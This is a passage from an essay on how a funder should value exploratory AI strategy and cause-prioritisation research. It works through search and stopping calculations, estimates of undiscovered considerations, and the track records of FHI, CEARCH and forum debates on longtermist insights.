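Both values must come from the same model, one that already allows for harms like A's. If the result is positive, doing one round of research and then choosing is better than choosing now, whether or not the options are independent. A negative result doesn't rule out doing the research, because the round might make later research more productive, as in the example of the researchers who needed a year of practice.

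The index for search also remains valid when options are correlated in limited ways. Fershtman and Pavan sort arms into categories, and a search may reveal facts shared by everything in a category. They also allow for research that reveals something about a whole group of options, as long as it reveals nothing about other groups. The funder could therefore give an index to a study of whether governments will listen to outside advice, if the answer matters only for a set of governance programmes, none of which the funder has started. The index would fail if the study also changed the value of A, or if the funder had to compare the study with a forecast of AI progress that affects every programme on the list.

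The case for funding long shots applies to research that looks for new programmes, because the funder can decline a bad one. Research on considerations can be valuable without a spectacular find, because even a fairly small chance of discovering that the current plan does serious harm can justify it. A funder that judged both kinds of research by the best new programme they might produce would undervalue research on considerations.

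The square-root rule for how many programmes to try assumes that each new one is an independent draw, so when programmes are correlated, the funder should count different kinds of programme rather than variations on one idea. If ten programmes all depend on governments listening to advice, trying all ten may teach the funder little more than trying two or three.

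## Estimating how much remains to be found

Most of the calculations for Programme C have used a 0.1 chance that a round of search finds it. That figure is ambiguous. The funder might be certain that C exists and give each round a 0.1 chance of finding it. Or the funder might think there is a 0.5 chance that C exists and, if it does, a 0.2 chance that a round will find it. The first round is worth the same in both cases. But if C may not exist, a round that fails to find it makes its existence less likely, so the next round is worth less.

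### When to give up

Suppose C may not exist, each round costs 10 units, and finding C would gain 300 units over Programme A. By Bayes' rule:

Chance that C exists after n empty rounds = 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.5)

| Empty rounds so far | Chance that C exists | Chance that the next round finds it | Expected gain from the next round, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 30.0 |
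| 4 | 0.29 | 0.058 | 17.4 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.035 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.029 | 8.6 |

After seven empty rounds, the eighth is still just worth its cost. If that is empty too, the funder should stop, because the ninth round would cost more than it is worth and every later round would be worth even less. The funder will not have ruled C out, because eight rounds will miss C about one time in six if it exists.

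The option to search in this way is worth about 64 units, far below the 200 units it would be worth if C certainly existed. The table compares three beliefs that all give the first round a 0.1 chance of success:

| Chance that C exists | Chance that a round finds it, if it exists | Empty rounds before stopping | Value of the option to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | No limit | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 8 | 64 |
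| 0.125 | 0.8 | 1 | 20 |

These differences in value all come from the later rounds.

The calculation also assumes that each round starts afresh and may go over the same ground as earlier ones. In a systematic search, which doesn't repeat ground, the chance that the next round succeeds can rise even as the chance that there is anything to find falls. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe someone looking for a letter that has a 0.8 chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 0.8 to a third, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 0.1 to a third, because only one drawer is left.

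Suppose the funder knows of five equally promising approaches that might lead to C, and each round of search exhausts one of them. The first round again has a 0.1 chance of success, but if the first four fail, the chance rises to about 0.17 in the fifth. The funder should therefore be willing to try all five approaches and then stop. This option is worth 110 units, compared with 64 for the search that may repeat itself, so it is useful to record which lines of research have failed.

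Intuition is a poor guide to these problems. Falk and colleagues gave 109 students a version of the desk problem with a visual aid, and 73 of them correctly worked out the chances for the next drawer. None of the students then solved a problem with the same structure about waiting for a late bus.

In some searches, the best policy is never to give up completely. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a searcher with many possible projects, of which at most one will succeed. The searcher tries the cheapest projects first, and the costs of the rest rise without limit. Each failure makes each remaining project more likely to succeed. For example, if there is a 0.5 chance that one of 100 equally likely projects works, each starts with a 0.005 chance, and after 50 failures each remaining project has a chance of about 0.0067.

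Suppose this searcher plans to stop after testing every project that is currently worth its cost. If they all fail, the next project, which costs only slightly more, becomes worth testing. Benkert and Letina prove that a searcher who has reason to start should therefore continue until something works, but less and less intensely. They warn outsiders against concluding too quickly that a search has gone on too long. The result holds only if the searcher can buy research in very small amounts. A funder that has to pay 10 units for each round can't do that, though it might keep one researcher on a question after closing the larger project.

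### What endless searching can guarantee

The stopping rule assumed that C, if it exists, has the same chance of being found in every round. Halpern, Rong and Saxena's model with the "explore" action, from *MDPs with Unawareness*, lets that chance change as failures accumulate. Its function D(j, t) is the probability that exploring finds a new action when j actions remain undiscovered and t − 1 attempts have already failed.

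How D changes with t depends on the problem. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it as she eliminates places. Someone testing possibilities at random has the same chance every time. Halpern and colleagues expect the chance to decrease for a person looking for a mathematical proof, who becomes more discouraged with each failure.

Their main theorem concerns D(1, t), the chance that attempt t succeeds when one action remains to be found. If these chances add up to a finite total, and none of them equals 1, no method can guarantee a long-run average reward close to the best possible. If the total is infinite, some method gets arbitrarily close to the best possible reward with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

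The reason lies in the chance of failing every time, which is the product of the separate chances of failure:

Chance of t failures in a row = (1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t))

This product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the D's, so it tends to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the product stays above some positive number, and even an endless search may miss the action.

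Halpern and colleagues give an example in which the chance of success on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)². The first attempt has a chance of 1/4, the second 1/9 and the third 1/16. The chance of failing on attempt t is t(t + 2)/(t + 1)², and when we multiply these terms together, nearly everything cancels:

Chance of t failures in a row = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

The probability that the search has not yet succeeded is 3/4 after one attempt and falls toward 1/2 without reaching it, so the search succeeds less than half the time however long it lasts. The searcher in the example knows that exactly one better action exists and how valuable it is, but this knowledge doesn't make the search more likely to succeed. A mathematician may likewise know what a proof would be worth without knowing how to find it.

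| Chance of success on attempt t | Sum of the chances | Chance of failing 10 times | Chance of failing 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 1/(t + 1) | Infinite | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Infinite | 0.11 | Almost 0 | 0 |

The first attempt in this example is more promising than the funder's first round, so a promising start doesn't show that continued searching will succeed. In the earlier case, where the chance of finding C began at 0.1 and halved with each search, the chances sum to only 0.2, so even an endless search would find C less than one time in five.

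Even if the chances of success on each attempt have an infinite sum, success may take too long to be useful. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, restate the condition for learning in a reasonable time, that the sum must grow at least as fast as a multiple of the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the chance of success on attempt t is 1/(t + 1), 19 attempts reduce the chance of failure to 5 per cent. If the chance of failure after t attempts fell only as 1/ln t, reaching 5 per cent would take about 485 million attempts.

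The theorem uses a policy's average reward over an unlimited future, which no finite number of wasted attempts can change, so it doesn't account for the cost of searching. In the funder's stopping problem, D is 0.2 in every round, so the sum is infinite. The funder would eventually find C, if it exists, by continuing to search, but should still stop after eight rounds.

Searching can also be worthwhile when no method can guarantee success. Suppose the funder knows that C exists, but the chance of finding it in round t is 1/(t + 1)². The first four rounds are each worth more than their cost of 10, and searching for up to four rounds gains about 90 units on average. For a funder with a limited budget, the chances of success in the first few rounds matter far more than whether the chances over all rounds have a finite sum. Halpern and colleagues left the problem of limited budgets to later work.

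### Counting kinds that nobody has seen

The funder still needs some basis for estimates such as 0.5 and 0.2. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a second trip might find. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes Corbet's question from two related ones: how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a new species, and how many species exist in total. A funder buying one more report mainly needs to know the chance that the next observation is new. One planning several years of research needs to know how many new finds to expect in that time, but neither needs to know how many considerations exist in total.

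The usual estimate for the next observation comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, whose theorem on free information appeared earlier. They developed it while trying to break German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is:

Chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

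To see why this is reasonable, suppose we remove one observation at random. It would have been new to someone who had seen only the others if its kind appears exactly once in the full set. The estimate treats the next observation like the removed one.

Suppose the funder reads 20 strategy reports and notes the main consideration in each. There are nine different considerations:

| Number of reports in which a consideration appears | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
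|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such considerations | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four considerations appear in only one of the 20 reports, so the estimated chance that the next report will contain a new one is 4/20 = 0.2. If all 20 reports had made the same point, the estimate would be zero.

Good and Toulmin later extended the method to predict the number of new kinds in a second sample of the same size. The estimate is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Corbet had found 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, so his estimate begins 118 − 74 + 44, as *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) explains. For the funder, the estimate is 4 − 2 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 3 new considerations in another 20 reports.

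Twenty reports are too few for a precise estimate. According to *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI, the error in a Good–Turing estimate is on the order of one over the square root of the number of observations. For the funder, that is about 0.22, as large as the estimate itself. Predicting further ahead is even harder. Eriksson notes that Good and Toulmin's formula becomes too erratic to use once the future sample is much larger than the past one. Other methods can predict somewhat further ahead, but long-range forecasts need an extra assumption about how common the rare species are.

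*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that, even with more data, no estimator of the unseen probability can make its error small relative to that probability for every possible distribution. An estimate of 0.001 is close to a true value of 0.01 in absolute terms but wrong by a factor of ten. That factor matters if the rare consideration would show that the funder's whole plan is harmful.

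These methods fit strategy research poorly for more basic reasons. They assume that observations are independent draws from an unchanging population, but researchers read one another's work and choose their topics. If many of them write about a fashionable argument, few considerations will appear only once and the estimate will be too low. If they avoid repeating published work, almost every consideration will appear only once and the estimate will be close to 1, even if ideas are running out. The population also changes, since each advance in AI can make new considerations relevant.

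Discoveries may also come in clusters. Species that share a habitat tend to turn up together, so Eriksson proposes treating each day's catch of butterflies, rather than each butterfly, as an independent draw. This accounts for some kinds of clustering but not all. If all the animals lived in one cave, an explorer would discover either none of them or all of them, and couldn't predict which from the number of earlier finds. A new concept in AI strategy might similarly reveal a dozen considerations at once.

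What counts as one consideration is also a matter of judgement. If the funder decides that two of the four considerations seen once are versions of the same argument, only two are left, and the estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If it decides instead that the five reports sharing the most common consideration make five different arguments, the estimate rises to 0.45. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, face the same problem in counting scientific theories. They exclude theories that differ only in a detail, such as a parameter's value, and otherwise leave the decision to scientists in the field. Biologists can often settle such questions by examining specimens, but strategy researchers have no comparable test.

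A new consideration may also be wrong or make no difference to any decision. *NOVA* applies Good–Turing to AI-generated ideas and notes that the estimate includes invalid ideas, so it gives only an upper limit for valid ones. In the funder's case, if a quarter of new considerations are sound and half of those would change its choice, a 0.2 chance of finding a new consideration means a 0.025 chance of finding a useful one. If a useful one gains the funder 300 units, the expected gain is 7.5 units, less than the cost of a round.

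The funder could reduce some of these problems by designing the count in advance. Suppose two teams work on the same question without conferring. One lists ten considerations, the other lists eight, and four appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's considerations, which suggests that it found about half of all the considerations, so the total is about 20. Together the teams found 14, so about six remain. But if the teams have similar training, they will tend to find and miss the same things, and the true total will be higher. The exercise is most informative when the lists hardly overlap, because similar training would have increased the overlap.

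### Inferring more surprises from past ones

A simpler argument for further search is that researchers have repeatedly found considerations that changed their priorities, so they will probably find more. EA Forum's *Crucial consideration* argues that the difficulty of influencing the far future and the recent neglect of the subject also "strongly suggest" that relevant crucial considerations remain undiscovered.

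How well past surprises predict future ones depends on why they happened. One of several explanations Bostrom suggests is inexperience. Billions of people have tried to live a good life and learned from the results, but hardly anyone has tried to steer civilisation over very long periods. If so, surprises should continue for as long as feedback remains scarce. Another explanation is that researchers recently acquired powerful new tools for finding such considerations and have not yet exhausted them. In that case, discoveries will become rarer as researchers exhaust the tools, and a count of past successes will overstate how much the next project is likely to find.

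The count is also hard to establish. If the chance of success is constant but initially unknown, Laplace's rule estimates it as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). With two crucial considerations from ten projects, the estimate is 3/12 = 0.25. If there were also 40 forgotten projects that found nothing, it is 3/52, or about 0.06. People remember discoveries better than fruitless searches, so an estimate from memory will usually be too high. Even 0.06 would justify a round that costs 10 and might gain 300, but only if past discoveries were worth about as much as C.

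The induction would be weak if a lack of surprises couldn't count against it. Dawid and colleagues analyse the corresponding argument in science, that a long failure to find alternatives to a theory supports the theory. They prove that it does under fairly mild assumptions, because the failure is evidence that few alternatives exist. But the failure is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and sometimes it is stronger evidence for that.

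The funder faces the same ambiguity. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that C doesn't exist, a 0.25 chance that it exists and each round has a 0.4 chance of finding it, and a 0.25 chance that it exists but current methods can't find it. The first round still has a 0.1 chance of success. The funder should now stop after three empty rounds, even though there is still a 0.38 chance that C exists. Repeating the same kind of search would be a waste, but a new method or a researcher from another field might justify starting again. Induction can therefore support the belief that important considerations remain even when another grant to search in the usual way isn't justified.

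If a funder raises its estimate of the chance of finding something because later arguments have often overturned earlier ones, it should also lower its estimate of how long the finding will last. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that, before the funder gets any benefit from C, another discovery will show that C is no better than A. The expected gain from finding C then falls from 300 to 210 units, and in the original stopping problem the funder should give up after six empty rounds instead of eight.

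## What exploratory strategy research has found so far

To estimate the chance that a round of research will find something, a funder would ideally use a list of past projects, including those that found nothing, but no such list exists for AI strategy research. The funder can instead draw on researchers' accounts of their own field's influence, their arguments about which recent ideas count as major, and figures published by two programmes that looked for new charitable causes.

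### What the field takes credit for

80,000 Hours argues that without such research, people probably wouldn't be thinking about many of the problems it now ranks as most pressing. It credits Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with helping to start the field of wild animal welfare. It also says macrostrategy helped motivate people to work on AI risks other than misalignment (the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend). Some now try to stop people from using AI to engineer pandemics, and others try to measure how far AI is disempowering people.

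These claims come from a guide that encourages readers to enter the field and doesn't count the projects that led nowhere. Some of the credit is also open to dispute. 80,000 Hours says that Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were the first to emphasise the interests of all future generations when comparing global problems. But Bostrom argued in 2003 that the possible size of the future makes it especially important to reduce risks to humanity's survival. The Future of Humanity Institute lists that paper among its key works, marked as older than the institute.

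Sandberg's (2024) history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is the most detailed account of what an exploratory research group found. He describes how the institute's researchers would check whether anyone could usefully study a neglected topic, produce a few results to show that they could, and hand the topic on as it matured. He names twelve concepts as part of the institute's legacy, including existential risk, crucial considerations and the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when any one of many well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone, because the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them takes it by mistake.

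Sandberg worked at the institute, and he warns that his account is biased and incomplete. He adds that for many topics, associates in its wider network did most of the field-building. At least three of the twelve concepts are older than the institute, which opened in 2005. Bostrom wrote about existential risk in a 2002 paper that also introduced differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. His 2003 paper introduced "astronomical waste", the value lost while humanity leaves most of the universe's resources unused.

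The list also doesn't show how many attempts the successes took. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books, some of them mainly to satisfy the terms of grants. Sandberg's breakdown of its funding up to 2016, which leaves out some research grants, adds up to a little over £4 million. If even one of the institute's ideas greatly improved how people handle AI, that was a bargain, but a funder can't tell from this what the next £4 million would buy.

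The clearest case of research changing a plan happened inside the institute. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing because the problem was much deeper than he had expected. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile, the institute hired two technical AI safety researchers and made AI one of its main subjects. It also moved away from the ethics of human enhancement, a major focus of its early years, because AI and existential risk seemed more urgent.

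We can be fairly confident that the research caused this change, since the researchers were changing their own plans. But they had already discussed the risks of AI for years. Their research raised the estimated value of an option already on their list, which the standard calculation can usually handle.

### Two ideas from first statement to action

AI companies took up the welfare of AI systems almost twenty years after the institute's early papers on it. In 2006 Bostrom asked what happens to conscious experience when a computer runs the same mind more than once. In 2011 he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the moral status of AI systems in a chapter on AI ethics. Shulman and Bostrom argued in 2021 that some digital minds might have much stronger moral claims than people do, and in 2022 they set out principles for a society of people and digital minds. The institute started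 a programme on digital minds, led by Robert Long. In 2023 Long, Patrick Butlin and colleagues published a method for assessing AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness. 80,000 Hours reports that AI welfare is on the agenda at Anthropic, and that researchers at other major AI companies are considering whether AI systems could be conscious.

The same few people took several of these steps, which is reasonable evidence that the early papers led to the later ones. It is less certain that the papers led to the last step. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how the idea reached Anthropic, and somebody at an AI company would probably have raised the question anyway once chatbots could talk fluently about feelings. The research may have mattered mainly by getting the question raised sooner and giving people some arguments to start from.

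Finding an idea early can still be worth a lot. Suppose Programme C yields 400 units a year, Programme A yields 100, and the funder's discount factor is 0.9. If nobody else would have thought of C, finding it is worth 300/(1 − 0.9) = 3,000 units. If somebody else would have found it three years later, the discovery is worth 300 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 813 units, and a funder who ignored this would overstate its value almost fourfold.

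The institute's work on AI governance led more directly to action. In a 2013 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how a race between AI developers could lead them to neglect safety. According to Sandberg, the institute increasingly realised that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because developers would still have to use it. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a governance programme, and published a research agenda in 2018. That same year, a report that grew out of one of the institute's workshops examined malicious uses of AI. The governance programme became the institute's largest team, and in 2021 it left Oxford to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

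Here the institute clearly caused the action, because it created the organisation, but it is less clear that research discovered the underlying idea. In *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research* (2020), Max Daniel discussed a suggestion that the need to build an AI policy field was one such insight. He agreed that it had dramatically changed how people in effective altruism used their resources. But he thought it was obvious to anyone who wasn't confident that AI would advance very suddenly. He also thought it was more like a good chief executive's strategic decision than a research finding. If he is right, a funder who wants more changes of this kind might do better to back people with good judgement than to pay for more research.

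The 2018 report gives some support to 80,000 Hours' claim about risks beyond misalignment, because it shows that people at the institute were studying misuse early. But many of its contributors came from elsewhere, so it doesn't show that the wider change depended on the institute.

### Major insights since 2015

In an August 2020 EA Forum post, Daniel mainly asked what major insights researchers had found since 2015. He wanted only ideas that no one had found before. His examples of major insights from before 2015 included longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. He also listed the claims that humanity is more likely to cause its own extinction than to die out naturally, and that AI could have as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. He considered the unilateralist's curse a borderline case.

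Tobias Baumann replied that no insight since 2015 had been both novel and major by this standard. He still thought the research was valuable, mostly because it had produced many smaller insights and people had refined and spread existing ideas. For example, people were taking a wider range of causes seriously, including invertebrate welfare and the governance of space. Views about AI had also become more varied than in 2015, when Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's dominated.

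Lukas Gloor listed insights that had mattered to him, including the long-term risks from malevolent people, the importance of developing peaceful ways to bargain, and what follows if people in a very large universe make correlated decisions. He gave only a 40 per cent chance that the last was new in the relevant sense.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, objected to the phrase "major insights" because she thought it implied that only conceptual arguments that overturn accepted views count as progress. Early research had produced such reversals because the questions were new, and she expected fewer in future. She pointed instead to later work on when advanced AI might arrive, how quickly it might then improve, and whether donors should give now or later. This work hadn't settled any of these questions, but all of it had helped her decide where Open Philanthropy's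 money should go.

The value of research depends on whether it improves a decision, which is close to Cotra's test. Novelty matters less, as an argument about patient philanthropy from the same discussion illustrates. Patient philanthropists invest their money to give more later. Philip Trammell had argued that because most people care too little about the future, donors who care about it as much as the present should invest instead of giving now. Michael Dickens thought this argument was new. Shulman replied that people had discussed it since before effective altruism began, and Owen Cotton-Barratt remembered hearing a version in about 2014. Trammell, who knew of no published source for his exact point, asked them to post any other unpublished insights so nobody would have to rediscover them.

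Trammell's paper could have discovery value for a funder who had never taken part in those private conversations, even if several people had thought of the idea first. Baumann likewise distinguished ideas that somebody has mentioned somewhere from ideas familiar enough to affect what people do. His answer of "none" is compatible with considerable discovery value.

Recent ideas also had less time to prove themselves. Cotton-Barratt described how an idea might begin as a joke, convince one person, spread through conversation, and become widely accepted only after somebody wrote a second, better explanation. This could take several years. Daniel added that scientists sometimes overlook a paper for decades, and gave a 1958 paper on artificial neural networks as an example.

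Such delays can make a productive field seem to be running out of ideas. Suppose a major idea takes between zero and ten years to be recognised, with every delay equally likely. By 2020, people would have recognised, on average, a quarter of the major ideas from the previous five years and three quarters of those from the five years before that. If researchers had found ideas at a constant rate, their output would seem to have fallen by two thirds.

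Daniel still treated the lack of major insights as modest evidence against the value of further research. He had expected somewhat more from such a young field, though he said he could easily be convinced that he had expected too much. Another participant, MichaelA, suggested that the researchers might have had less training and experience than those in most academic fields. Stefan Schubert proposed that the early researchers were good enough to find most of the major insights quickly.

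Schubert's explanation reflects better on the researchers but gives a funder less reason to make another grant. Funding can help researchers get better training, but it won't make the remaining discoveries easier if the field has already made the easiest ones.

Daniel suspected that progress now depended less on individual insights and more on many people each studying part of a problem. He would rather have ten thorough studies of narrow questions than ten quick attempts at the whole problem, even if eight of the ten proved useless, because others could build on the remaining two. On this view, a funder who counts only decisive papers will miss much of what the field produces.

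### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Five years later, *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find?* (OscarD, 2025) reviewed the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. OscarD imagined a junior adviser looking for novel insights that could significantly change what a large organisation sympathetic to longtermism should do, and found no such insights in the book.

OscarD's review sorts 30 essays, not counting the introduction, into three groups. Four restated familiar ideas, twelve started from empirical or moral assumptions too different from the reviewer's own, and fourteen were interesting but had too little practical relevance. The review gave seven of the 30 honourable mentions.

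The twelve essays in the second group show a weakness in this test. A crucial consideration may be an argument against something the reader takes for granted, and a reader who sets such arguments aside can't discover that they are right. OscarD answers some of these arguments. In response to an essay on animals, for example, OscarD argues that digital minds will vastly outnumber animals if they become common. But in other cases, OscarD mostly reports not sharing the essay's moral outlook.

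OscarD considers three explanations for the lack of new ideas:

- Books like this may exist to give a young field academic credibility. OscarD finds this the most convincing explanation.
- Academic publishing is slow, so new ideas tend to appear first in blog posts and working papers.
- Early researchers may already have found the easiest ideas.

A funder should expect less from new research only if ideas are running out, and OscarD thinks a single book is weak evidence that they are. A better test would compare many works from different years and different kinds of publication. For now, OscarD leans towards funding somewhat less longtermist philosophy, but would still fund some exploratory work even if decades passed without a new crucial consideration.

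To show that the standard wasn't impossibly high, OscarD lists ideas that would have met it. One is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, which says there may be a level of technology at which civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world coordinates in the right way. Another is patient philanthropy, which Baumann and Daniel had said was not novel. So even if both reviews found nothing that met their standards, we can't treat them as evidence of a trend, because the reviewers disagree about which ideas count.

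The commenter cb agreed that longtermist ideas had become harder to find since about 2017, but said this book had done little to change their mind. They thought that few authors can write something important, plausible and new that also meets academic standards, and that people slightly overrate fundamental ideas compared with the further arguments about the present world that turn those ideas into practical advice. OscarD accepted that important empirical findings should count and might still be easier to make.

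David Moss suggested that people may be spending less time on these questions. If researchers found six major ideas in 300 years of combined work and later found two in 100, ideas would be appearing less often, but each would still take an average of 50 years of work to find. Moss added that people have more new ideas per hour when many others are working on similar questions. If so, a funder who responded to a shortage of ideas by cutting support could make the shortage worse. Neither OscarD nor the participants in Daniel's discussion measured how much work went into the ideas they compared.

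Jakob Lohmar objected that the review focused on new ideas and gave too little credit to essays that test existing ones. Without such criticism, he argued, researchers would have too many ideas and no way to separate the good from the bad. The earlier example of Programme D illustrates his point, because finding D was worth nothing to a funder who couldn't test it.

*Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a forum essay from December 2025, is harsher. It finds that every proposed longtermist intervention fails at least one of four criteria, and criticizes people for declaring longtermism important before they had any solid advice to offer. This is a serious objection to valuing research by counting its ideas, since many of them may never change a decision. But it applies less directly to AI strategy, where people can have reasons to act that don't depend on longtermism.

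### Programmes that counted their searches

Two programmes have reported both how many candidates they considered and how many succeeded. Both looked for promising causes in general, and most of their successes concern health, so their figures are only a rough guide to AI strategy research.

Joel Tan founded the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) in 2022. In *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH)*, Tan (2022) hoped to discover a "Cause X" every three years. A Cause X is an overlooked cause far more important than the ones people already support. Each candidate would get a week of research. Candidates that then looked at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities would get two more weeks, and those that still passed would get another four.

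Tan began with fungal disease, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and expected them to rank in that order. But Tan estimated defence against asteroids at 2.1 times the level of GiveWell's top charities, vaccines for fungal disease at 1.7 times, and lobbying for nuclear disarmament at 0.4 times. All three fell short of the threshold. Tan took the unexpected order as slight evidence against choosing research topics by intuition, though the top two estimates are too close for their order to mean much.

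According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research*, CEARCH listed 650 causes, researched about 20 of them and identified three as especially cost-effective: policies to reduce salt consumption, taxes on sugary drinks, and plans to prevent famine after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. CEARCH had raised $262,000, or about $87,000 for each of these three, though it also spent time on other work.

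The search for health policies led to action fairly quickly. CEARCH helped a salt-reduction charity in the Philippines get a $100,000 grant. By February 2024, Charity Entrepreneurship, a charity incubator, was looking for founders for another salt-reduction charity. In the report behind that proposal, *Advocacy for salt intake reduction*, Fairless (2024) thanks Tan for extensive support and advice. This is clearer evidence of influence than we have for AI welfare. But doctors have long known that too much salt raises blood pressure, so the idea was new only to donors who hadn't considered funding salt policy.

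CEARCH's estimates also fell as it did more research. Its estimate for work on high blood pressure went from 300 times the level of GiveWell's top charities to 80 times, and then to 30. Tan had warned that early estimates tend to be too high, partly because a more detailed plan includes more steps that could fail. A much smaller correction could change the funder's decision. If Programme C turned out to be worth 200 units instead of 400, a 0.1 chance of finding it would be worth 0.1 × (200 − 100) = 10 units instead of 30, only just enough to justify a round of search.

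Tan had also speculated that a Cause X might be 1,000 or even 10,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. CEARCH estimates that its three successes are 30 to 50 times as cost-effective as those charities, which is above its working threshold but far below Tan's figures. Some readers had doubted from the start that a systematic search would find much. One replied to Tan that people in effective altruism had always looked for new causes, and had probably failed to find better ones because the existing ones were already very good.

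CEARCH's supporters are not neutral either. Charity Entrepreneurship, whose training programme produced CEARCH, cites its own "independent" estimate that an organisation of this kind would be about eight times as cost-effective as the best existing causes.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited the public to suggest new areas for it to fund or to answer questions it had chosen. Smith reports in *Cause Exploration Prizes* that it received more than 150 good-faith submissions. An essay on pesticides and other substances that damage the nervous system won the top prize of $25,000. Essays on violence against women and girls, sickle cell disease and shareholder activism won $15,000 each, and another 20 entries received $500 each. None of the four main prizes went to an essay about AI.

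A prize meant the judges found an entry useful. Smith says it didn't necessarily mean Open Philanthropy agreed with the essay, so we can't infer from the number of winners how many new causes Open Philanthropy decided to fund.

| Search | Candidates | Successes | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEARCH | About 20 causes researched | 3 | Looked at least ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities |
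| Cause Exploration Prizes | Over 150 submissions | 4 main prizes | Judges found the entry especially useful |
| OscarD's review | 30 essays | 0 | Novel insight that could significantly change what an organisation does |

The success rates range from zero to 15 per cent, largely because the three searches defined success differently. The funder's 0.1 chance of finding Programme C falls within this range, but the range is weak support for that figure. C would be four times as good as the best known option, and none of the searches shows how often AI strategy research finds something that much better.

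Funders could collect more useful figures themselves. Before each project starts, they could write down which decisions it might change, and a few years later check whether it changed them. They would need to include the projects that found nothing, and to have someone other than the researchers judge the results.

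## Whether discovery can make decisions worse

A funder who finds a bad new option can decline it, so the discovery value of a new action is never negative. A new consideration can't hurt on average either, if the funder gives it the right weight. But real funders misjudge what they find, and other people may use a discovery in ways the funder never would. Galanis showed that even true information can mislead someone who draws the wrong conclusions from their own awareness.

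### False alarms and missing counterarguments

In an earlier example, Programme A had a 0.05 chance of a hidden harm, and research that always found the harm was worth 17.5 units. Suppose the same researchers sometimes produce a convincing but false argument. If A is harmless, there is a chance f that they report a harm anyway, and the funder believes them, switches to Programme B and loses 50 units. The research is then worth:

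0.05 × 350 − 0.95 × f × 50 = 17.5 − 47.5f

The research is still worth about 13 units if f is 0.1, but it loses about 6 if f is 0.5. A funder who knew that false alarms were that common would ignore the reports, so the research would be worth nothing instead of losing value. But nobody has measured the rate of false alarms in AI strategy research, and the lack of feedback makes it hard to learn. A funder can lose in the same way by overestimating a new programme and switching to it.

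True considerations can also mislead a funder who finds only some of them. Suppose A is valued at 100 units, but this estimate omits two effects. A will draw researchers away from another project, a loss of 80 units, and newcomers will fill the vacant posts and gain experience worth 90 units. A is really worth 100 − 80 + 90 = 110 units, but a funder who finds only the loss will value it at 20.

| What the funder has noticed | Apparent value of A | Choice | Actual result |
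|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 100 | A | 110 |
| Only the lost researchers | 20 | B | 50 |
| Both effects | 110 | A | 110 |

A funder who acts on the loss alone does 60 units worse than one who never looked. Bostrom's series of arguments about nanotechnology carries the same risk, because whether someone funds the technology depends on which argument they stop at.

Suppose there is only a 0.5 chance that newcomers will fill the posts. If they won't, noticing the lost researchers gains 30 units, because B's 50 is better than A's 20. If they will and the funder doesn't notice, switching to B loses 60. A search that reveals the newcomers 80% of the time is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 60 = 9 units. One that reveals them only 30% of the time is worth 15 − 21 = −6 units, so a funder who takes every finding at face value would do better without the search.

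The funder can avoid this loss by allowing for arguments the search may have missed. If the less thorough search finds only the lost researchers, there is still a 0.41 chance that newcomers will fill the posts. That makes A worth about 57 units on average, so the funder should keep it. But to do this, the funder has to estimate how often a counterargument exists and how much it would matter.

### Discoveries that other people use

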